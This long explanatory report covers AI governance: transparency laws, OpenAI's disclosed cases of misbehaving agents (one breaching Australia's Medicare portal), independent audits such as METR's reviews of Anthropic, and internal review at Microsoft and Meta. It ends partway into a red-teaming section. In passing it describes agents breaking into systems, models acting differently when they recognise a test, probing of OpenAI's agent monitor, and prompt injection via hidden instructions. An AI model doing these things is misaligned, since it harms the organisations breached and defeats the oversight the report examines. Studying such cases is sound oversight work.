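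By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

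SB 53 did not compel OpenAI to publish any of these incidents, because even a reportable incident goes to the state in confidence. The California and New York laws also do not require a developer to warn an organisation whose systems its model has broken into, unless that organisation is the authority that must be told in an emergency.

| Disclosure by OpenAI | Did SB 53 require it? | Who receives it |
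|---|---|---|
| Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments at each release | Yes, though the Midas Project alleges gaps | The public |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | The state, in confidence |
| The Hugging Face attack | No | The public |
| The 19 cases of misbehaving agents | No duty to publish them | The public |
| Notice of the Medicare breach | No duty to notify Australia | The Australian government |

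The public therefore knows most about the incidents that OpenAI chose to reveal. A developer that kept similar incidents quiet would have a better public record, so we can't compare companies' safety by counting published cases. The Medicare case also shows the weakness of voluntary notice, since Australia could not investigate a breach it hadn't heard about or protect its system against it.

### Trust but verify

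Defenders of SB 53 do not expect it to make AI safe by itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the results, and public bodies check those disclosures.

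*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Several people behind the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

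Some evidence supports this view. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises only because the company had published them, and SB 53 made breaking them a possible offence rather than just an embarrassment. The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the law's definition of an incident, and within a month a large developer had asked lawmakers to close it. But OpenAI disclosed that attack voluntarily. If it had stayed silent, SB 53 would not have produced the evidence that the law needed changing.

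These laws rely much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but gives the state no specific power to inspect a model or order an audit. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and the evaluator METR has examined some developers with their cooperation. An audit would add little, though, if a company's framework were so vague that almost any conduct complied with it. Gallagher suggests copying financial accounting, where an independent body overseen by a federal regulator, rather than the companies themselves, writes the standards.

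California's provisions for learning from experience are narrow. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which excluded the Hugging Face attack. From the same date, the state's emergency office must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. If the office applies the definition as it did in that case, its first report could show no incidents for a year in which AI models broke into several organisations.

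## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

An independent auditor could examine a developer's internal conduct and compare it with the developer's promises. How much the auditor can establish depends on the question and on what the developer lets them see.

### Four questions for an auditor

The developer in the earlier example promised not to release a model scoring above 60 on its cyberattack test until outside experts had confirmed the safeguards. Suppose it now releases a model with a reported score of 55. An auditor can easily check that the framework exists and covers the topics the law lists. To find out whether the company followed the framework, the auditor would need internal records, such as the test logs and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The auditor would also interview the staff involved and confirm that the company released the same model it had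 tested.

The company could pass both checks with a bad test. For example, its testers might have given the model one attempt at each task, when it would have scored 72 with ten. The auditor has to run the model to discover this, preferably in a version without safeguards, because a model may refuse tasks that it is able to do.

Judging whether the model is acceptably safe is harder still. The auditor would need to know how well the safeguards work in real use, how the company uses the model internally, and whether it has stronger models it hasn't disclosed. The state laws don't define "acceptably safe", so someone would also have to do that.

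| Question | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the framework exist and cover the required topics? | Published documents |
| Did the company follow it? | Internal records, staff interviews, proof that the tested and released models match |
| Were the tests sound? | The model itself, with and without safeguards, plus the company's test methods and full results |
| Is the model acceptably safe? | All of the above, plus records of real and internal use, training data, computing records and unreleased models |

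### What Illinois and California have enacted

Illinois's SB 315 is so far the only state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins give 7 July). The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the requirement that large developers have a framework takes effect the same day, a year after the rest of the act.

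*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that each developer must retain an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. The developer therefore picks the auditor and, if "retain" has its ordinary meaning, pays them, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment there. A compliance audit answers the first two questions in the table, but it assesses the quality of the tests only to the extent that the act or the company's own framework sets a standard for them.

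The act also has rules on the auditor's access and on publication, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reports that a company must publish a suitably redacted version of the audit report and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. Officials will be able to see what the public cannot if their copies are complete, but if those are redacted too, the attorney general will first have to know that the missing material is worth requesting.

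On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing, neither of which requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 provides for "independent verification organisations" that assess AI systems and models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary framework with rules on the organisations' expertise, methods and independence. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

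| Law | What it sets up | Must any developer have an audit? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of compliance | Yes, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Independent verification organisations | No | 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Registry of AI auditors | No | Probably 1 January 2027, the usual date for California bills |

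No state law will therefore require a frontier developer to open its records to an auditor before 2028. California's bills may help produce better auditors by then. SB 813 seems to have changed considerably in the legislature. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June version, gives the bill's subject as a state commission on AI standards and safety, while CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the enacted law under "Independent verification organizations".

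### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest thing to a working audit of a frontier AI developer is a voluntary arrangement. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined Anthropic several times in 2026 under terms that changed.

In May METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR judged that the report did not adequately support the company's conclusion.

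METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model was not capable enough. Opus 4.6 was already on the market, so the review could not have influenced the decision to release it. METR published one review of the original public report and another of the corrected version it expected from Anthropic.

METR also tested new models. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, with access to the model for ten working days and permission to read its written reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR worked unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved.

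A later review had narrower access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the company's August report using only its internal version. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers can know this only because the reviewers disclosed it.

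By the time that review appeared, Anthropic had announced a different arrangement, promising METR "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a report for a Ukrainian news site, gives the details. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gives up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

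Anthropic compared the scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The working conditions may be similar, but a bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank cannot end the arrangement, whereas METR is inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

### The November assessment

On 5 November, METR published its most ambitious assessment, which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to understand each one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's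 models for free during the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers reduces that estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

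Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this assessment, a broader scope than the categories it had announced in October.

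The most useful finding came from the comparison with Anthropic's own August report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, reports that the private version differed: its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

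Anthropic's public report described the speed-up of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2", which was the threshold in its safety policy. That wording would also be true of a speed-up of 1.97, so readers could not tell how close the company was to the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Readers could not have learned of that possibility from the public report.

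Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a factor of two is large. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labour and computing power count equally, their labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because easy improvements run out. Each step rests on a rough assumption, but a small change in the headline figure implies a much larger change in how the company works.

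### What Anthropic changed afterwards

In Cotra's summary, Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress that the company observes *or expects* at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In the week METR published, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's figures showed that Anthropic had already met it.

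That wording went further than the August report, but it concerned expected progress, while METR had measured past progress. The policy counts both, so Anthropic could reach the threshold on its own forecasts without accepting METR's figures.

METR's assessment may have influenced Anthropic's filing. Anthropic had to read the assessment before publication to redact it, so it probably knew the findings when it filed. But Anthropic also had its own forecasts and was about to sell shares, and a company that misleads investors about a known risk can face expensive lawsuits. The assessment probably made it harder for Anthropic to stay vague in public, though nobody outside the company can tell whether it changed the filing's wording.

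After the November findings, Anthropic changed what it told investors, but by early December it does not appear to have delayed a release or altered a model. It had already offered evaluators more generous terms, which Сизов links to calls for independent checks after a series of incidents with AI agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous report, so METR was judging the company against a threshold that the company itself had recently changed.

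Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for gaps in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production systems, but METR has not verified the patches.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a system of regular independent audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier auditing, and his co-authors include staff of METR and other organisations that might do the audits. They would benefit from more demand for audits, but they also know the practical problems better than most people.

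Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of models and decision-making. A test of a single released product could miss an unreleased model that staff use every day. They also want auditors to state how much confidence each audit justifies, on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Main evidence | What it could detect | What it could miss |
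|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Company statements and limited testing | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Evidence the auditor gathers directly | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
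| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, staff and records, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

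Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second soon. The third is very difficult today and the fourth is infeasible, though the paper suggests both might become possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

By these criteria, METR's November assessment was close to the second level in access and length, but it covered a single question, and Anthropic withdrew one check partway through. For that check, METR had planned to examine how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. An auditor would also need accounts of computing power to detect a model that the company had not mentioned.

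The paper bases its model for supervising AI auditors on finance. In the United States, a nonprofit called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and can discipline the firms that audit public companies. A similar body for AI could approve standards and remove accreditation from lenient auditors. Illinois's law starts with the demand for audits and California's registry with the supply of auditors, but neither state yet has a body with the PCAOB's record of inspecting audit work.

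### Finding auditors and letting them in

Few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks of work. If a full yearly audit took five times as much work, ten developers would need fewer than 30 full-time auditors, but developers want to hire the same people. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work.

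Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors subcontract specialised work, accrediting them by field and requiring a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. A waiting period protects independence but worsens the shortage, at least at first, because auditors must wait to hire some of the most experienced people.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Illinois fines developers at most $1 million for a first violation, so a developer would save little by skipping a thorough audit that cost the same amount. It could save more by buying a shallow audit, unless the state requires a minimum depth.

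Auditors' access depends more on the developer's goodwill than on money. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, which removes the conflict of interest that the Gujarat reform addressed. But it needs the company to invite it back, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A legal right to an audit, as in Illinois, would ensure that some auditor has access, but a developer could still replace a critical auditor with a more agreeable one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that prevent this, payment by someone other than the developer at the higher levels, and a rule that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason.

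### Secrecy

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. An audit report that explained how Anthropic had doubled its pace could help a less careful competitor do the same, and a detailed account of security weaknesses could help a thief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a necessary condition of METR's inside access.

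The proposed answer is to give the full report to the company's board and, where appropriate, regulators, and a shorter one to the public. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment and other internal evidence. Such confidential access would have let officials compare the two versions of the August report before METR published anything. It works only if officials have the expertise to understand the material. The company also should not be the sole judge of what competitors could exploit. METR's right to criticise redactions is a partial check, because METR can tell the public that a deletion was unjustified but cannot restore the text.

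### Models that change, or that recognise a test

METR examined Claude Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. A yearly audit of either model would have been out of date within months. If METR's estimate is right, AI now progresses about as much in the year between audits as it used to in two years.

Brundage and colleagues propose basing the audit schedule on what is being audited. Auditors could review things that change slowly, such as management and staff culture, at long intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and software would continuously check for changes in the model's behavior. Auditors would list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse if any of them stopped holding. Illinois's yearly compliance audit is best suited to the things that change slowly, and would be weak evidence about a model released the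 month after the audit ended.

More frequent tests don't help if a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's August report lists this as a limit of its own assessment and notes that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Auditors can look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning, or compare test results with records of ordinary use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Reading that reasoning catches a model that writes down its suspicion, but a model could also adjust its behaviour without mentioning why.

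Tests can fail to show the full extent of a model's abilities even when the model is not hiding anything. In June, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 and still could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the model's mistakes on difficult tasks and partly on a small amount of additional evidence supplied by Anthropic.

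## Internal review before release

A company's own reviewers can start while a product is still a proposal. By contrast, METR's outside review of Anthropic's February risk report came out when the model was already on the market. Internal reviewers can also read the training data, question the engineers and test unfinished versions. Raji, Smart and colleagues point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) that outside researchers usually lack this access.

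Faults are also cheaper to fix early. Larkfield, the invented hiring-software company, would have had to spend $500,000 to remove the career-gap penalty from a model it was already selling, against an expected loss of $250,000 from leaving it in. If a reviewer had questioned the inclusion of career gaps in the list of planned inputs before training, dropping them might have cost $20,000, because there was no model to retrain and no customer used to the old rankings. Larkfield would then have made the change out of self-interest, even with the same one-in-ten chance of getting caught. But the reviewer would have had to spot the problem, and someone at the company would have had to take the concern seriously.

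### The five stages of an internal audit

Raji, who co-wrote the follow-up to Gender Shades, worked with a team mostly from Google on a procedure for auditing AI inside a company. They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance. They illustrated the procedure with an invented consultancy with two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

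1. *Scoping.* The auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could affect. They write a social impact assessment, which covers the kinds of harm the system could do to people's health, rights or family life, and how severe each could be.
2. *Mapping.* They record who is building the system and start a list of ways it could fail. The photo booth might not respond to autistic people or to people from cultures where smiling is less usual. A false alarm from the screening tool could break up a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.
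3. *Collecting documents.* They gather the model card and a description of the training data, and ask the engineers to fill any gaps. For the photo booth, they learn that 78 per cent of the people in the training pictures are 45 or younger.
4. *Testing.* They try to make the system fail in the ways they listed, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. *Reflection.* They compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree a plan for repairs with the engineers.

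The consultancy might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and release it switched off by default. It might delay or cancel the screening tool. The company's leaders decide after the auditors present their findings, so an auditor can recommend cancelling a project but cannot require it.

The procedure sets no standard for passing. Raji and colleagues ask how similar a system's results for different groups must be to count as acceptable, but they do not answer the question. They also let each company choose which systems to audit. Because both clients are invented, they explain how such an audit would work but do not test whether it changes products.

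### A current procedure at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes the company's current procedure for reviewing generative AI products. An employee answers a few factual questions about a planned product, and software uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. The product team then identifies the risks, measures them and adds safeguards. A product needs a further "Sensitive Use" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews.

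Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars, needed a Sensitive Use review because it can act on a user's behalf. The reviewers worked with Microsoft's red team and identified several main risks. One was that someone could take control of the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document. The developers made Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June.

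In another case, testers of an image generator, MAI-Image-1, found that a request for people jumping on a trampoline could produce pictures of children even though the request hadn't mentioned them. The team made the child-safety filter stricter, although this also blocked some harmless pictures. Microsoft made these changes before release, but it also chose which cases to publish.

It is harder to find out whether Microsoft's reviewers can stop a release. In the image-generator case, assessment teams checked the results at each release checkpoint, but Microsoft's account of its release reviews does not include the number of refusals. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's claim that it has declined to build and deploy some AI applications. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme in which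 developers describe their safety practices, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a frontier risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements how often reviewers refuse a project or whether a product executive can overrule them.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The most direct evidence that early review changes projects comes from the first year of a Stanford review board, which examined 41 proposals for AI research (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). Applicants to a large funding programme had to write a short statement of their project's risks to society and how its design would reduce them. For example, a team building software to keep students in education might notice that the software could favour students who are easiest to retain. The team could then bring in an expert on inclusive education and test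 the software on different groups.

A panel from departments including computer science, medicine and philosophy read the statements and could ask for changes. The programme released no money until a project had finished the process. The panel could recommend against funding, but the programme kept the final decision.

Researchers had at least one exchange with the panel on about 16 of the 41 proposals, including all the large ones and 29 per cent of the small ones. In the survey, all the researchers were willing to submit future projects to the review, and 58 per cent said it had influenced their project's design. That is higher than the share of proposals that led to an exchange, so writing the statement may have been enough to change some projects.

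These figures record what researchers felt. The study had no comparison group, and nobody measured whether the finished technology did less harm. The board's designers also ran the study, although they had outsiders conduct the interviews. Researchers who hope for another grant have some reason to speak favorably of the board.

A company preparing a launch can lose more from a review than Stanford's researchers could. The researchers were applying for funding and had not started work. They had no customers waiting, and a few weeks' delay would rarely have let a competitor overtake them. A product team may already have spent millions by the time of its review, and every week of delay can cost sales. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could gain leverage like Stanford's by requiring a review before a team gets new staff or interns, which would also make the review happen earlier.

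Academic conferences review ethics much later, when a paper is finished. In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. But *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) points out that earlier studies of such reviews did not examine whether the reviews shaped the research.

### Eight developers and fourteen legal requirements

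Most studies inside companies are small and rely on what staff say. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) is the most detailed one on turning the EU AI Act into engineering work. The study took place at a startup that makes AI tools for industrial training and has about ten people in development and related roles. The startup's products are not high-risk under the act, but its managers wanted to prepare in case later ones were. Jarvers was also the startup's AI governance officer.

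Jarvers condensed the relevant articles into 14 requirements, such as keeping logs and telling users when they are dealing with AI. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner discussed them in a 90-minute workshop, the most time management would pay for. They split into three groups to note what the company already did and suggest what else it could do. They then agreed where to place each requirement on a chart of impact against effort. An outside researcher helped run the workshop and took notes, and the participants answered surveys before and after it.

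| How staff saw the requirement | Example | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for their own work | Logging what the AI system does | Installed a monitoring tool that also helps developers trace customers' errors |
| Already met | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Checked the existing design, found it sufficient and documented it |
| Costly and of little use to the product | Technical documentation, data governance and risk management | Planned a first step for each, such as diagrams of the software and its data flows |

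The staff put technical documentation, data governance and risk management in the high-effort, low-impact quarter of the chart, labelled "Money Pit". Developers said documentation had "negligible" benefit beyond compliance. They already looked for risks informally when they tested and debugged code, and thought a formal process would mainly serve auditors. Data governance confused them because the startup builds on other companies' models and trains none of its own. The EU had promised small companies a simpler documentation template, but it had not appeared eighteen months after the act became law.

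Developers can fall into box-ticking without meaning to deceive anyone. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos argue that developers engage with a rule when they can see how it helps users or improves the product, and are likely to treat it superficially when it seems to help only an inspector. After the workshop, seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and money.

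The chart records developers' views of each requirement's impact, so it does not show that the three unpopular requirements are useless. Documents written for an auditor are supposed to help people outside the company. Larkfield's engineers might well have put an examination of the training data in the same quarter of the chart, although it could have led them to the career-gap penalty.

Another problem for the law is that the team saw the least value in the requirements most likely to make it do something new. Staff mostly welcomed the requirements that they already met or had their own reasons to meet. For instance, the team had planned to install the monitoring tool for debugging, so the act had little to do with that decision.

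One workshop cannot show how common this is. The participants knew that a colleague was running the study and could identify their answers. Their company already held two management certificates and faced no penalty under the high-risk rules. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed the work for eight weeks, too short a time to learn whether the documentation became a formality or the products became safer. One participant now saw governance "less like a necessary evil", but that view may change under a tight deadline.

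Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos also discuss broader fieldwork. Ruster and Davis studied three AI startups and found that principles and daily practice developed together, without a clear gap between them. Ali and colleagues found that staff who work on AI ethics often lack formal authority and have to persuade product teams. Both studies help explain how reviews work, but neither shows what share of products the reviews change.

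### Meta's automated reviews

Meta reviews far more projects than Stanford did. Its *Privacy progress update* reports an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices reviewed each month. Until 2025, human reviewers did almost all of this work and had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users.

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, May 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. At 1,800 reviews a month, that would leave about 180 for people. A product team now fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" listing the risks and how to address them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but according to the documents, the product team largely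 decides when to request human review.

Meta says in its defence that it automates only low-risk decisions, keeps experts for difficult ones and audits what the software decides. According to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the system sends people any issue that it flags or does not cover. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, adds in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI can find problems while engineers are still writing code. The argument is plausible for familiar faults, because software can check every product against a rule on deleting users' data, while a tired reviewer may overlook the rule.

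Critics doubt that Meta will automate only low-risk decisions. The documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

The privacy advocacy group EPIC argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that software cannot judge how a product will affect people in context or make up for a bad company policy. EPIC notes that Meta tightened its limits on chatbots only after news outlets reported that the chatbots had held sexual conversations with minors. A human reviewer or a program might have approved a chatbot after checking it against the old limits.

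The order of the checks matters too. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reports that AI reviews low-risk updates first and people audit them later. If the audit takes place after launch, users may encounter a fault before any person has looked for it. The earlier automated checks may make up for this with known faults, but they are less likely to catch a problem nobody has written a rule for.

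Meta dismissed more than 100 risk staff in October 2025. In March 2026, Protti wrote that "the results are clear", but gave no figures for faults caught, faults missed or launches delayed. Later that year, a breach involving Meta's AI support tool affected tens of thousands of Instagram users, according to Android Authority. A good review might have found the weakness, but no evidence has emerged that the automated system approved the tool, so it is still unclear whether automation has made Meta's products safer or more dangerous.

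### A company judging its own case

The main objection to internal review is that the reviewers work for the company that wants to sell the product, and outsiders rarely see what they write. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can become "reputation management", and they see internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks.

Microsoft and Meta could report the same number of internal reviews even if their reviewers approved every project, so the totals don't show whether review has any effect. It would be more useful to know how many projects the reviewers changed, delayed or stopped, and how often managers overruled them. A low number of refusals would still be ambiguous, because a team that expects a refusal may fix or drop its project first. Reviews also differ in who makes the final decision.

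| Review | What normally has to happen before a project goes ahead | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues' procedure | An audit and a plan for repairs | The company's leaders |
| Stanford | The researchers complete the review | The funding programme |
| Microsoft | A check of test results and safeguards | Unclear from its published account |
| Meta before the 2025 change | Human reviewers approve the update | The reviewers, in the ordinary process |
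| Meta after the change, most projects | The team meets the requirements in an automated decision | The product team, which confirms its own compliance |

Defenders of internal review reply that the law can require companies to do it and to show outsiders the records. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight* explains that a 2020 US Federal Trade Commission order already requires Meta to assess the privacy and security risks of every new or modified product that uses consumer data. Meta must also document its safeguards and keep records for the Commission or an independent assessor.

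The assessor found "several gaps and weaknesses" in Meta's privacy programme, according to AdExchanger's *The FTC Is Playing the Long Game With an Eye on Meta*. Meta responded to the FTC's criticism in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) with figures on effort, including more than $5 billion of investment by the end of 2023 and over 200,000 hours of auditing for a single two-year assessment. Neither figure shows how many products the programme made safer.

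Alongside that criticism, the Commission had proposed barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until it had shown the outside assessor that its privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps, according to the think tank American Action Forum. This would have given the assessor's work much more force, but it could also have delayed a harmless product, or even a safety improvement, because of an unrelated gap in the programme. Meta has fought the plan in court, and in April 2026 the government was still asking a judge not to block the case, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026).

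A duty to review does not guarantee the quality of the reviews. The 2020 order was in force when Meta automated its process, and the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2025) complained in a letter that Meta had cut staff who worked on reviews the Commission required. An internal announcement left decisions about products and user data in Europe with Meta's Irish headquarters, which Allyn and Bond suggest could partly shield European users from the change. Stricter EU law may be the reason, but the announcement does not establish that people will keep doing the reviews there.

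Opening the records may also make reviewers less candid. A reviewer who expects a court or journalist to read a note may write "some risk to younger users" instead of "this will hurt teenagers". Confidential access for a regulator reduces that problem, but the public then has to trust the regulator to act.

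## Red-teaming and other testing before release

A red team tests a product by trying to make it fail, rather than by reading its documents to judge whether it might. Finding no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

### From choosing harms to a release decision

Suppose a pharmacy chain is about to launch a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It first chooses which harms to test for, such as wrong doses and leaks of customers' prescriptions. That choice determines whom to recruit, since pharmacists will notice a dangerous dose and security specialists are better at finding leaks. The chain then decides how long the testers get and what they can see. Testers who see only what a customer sees learn what a customer could do. If they can also see why the safeguards blocked or passed each message, they find weak points sooner, though a real attacker would not have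 that information.

The testers record each failure in enough detail for engineers to reproduce it. They rate it by how much harm it could do and how easily somebody could trigger it. The engineers might then retrain the model, add a filter or remove a feature. Afterwards, the testers repeat the original request and try variations on it. They also ask harmless questions, because a filter that blocks every question about painkillers is no use to patients. Finally, a manager decides whether to release the chatbot, delay it or try it in a few branches first.

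*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's exercises, describes the aim of red-teaming as imitating real attacks on whole systems. A leak in a pharmacy's chatbot might come from its link to the prescription database, and testers with access to only the language model would miss it.

### What developers publish

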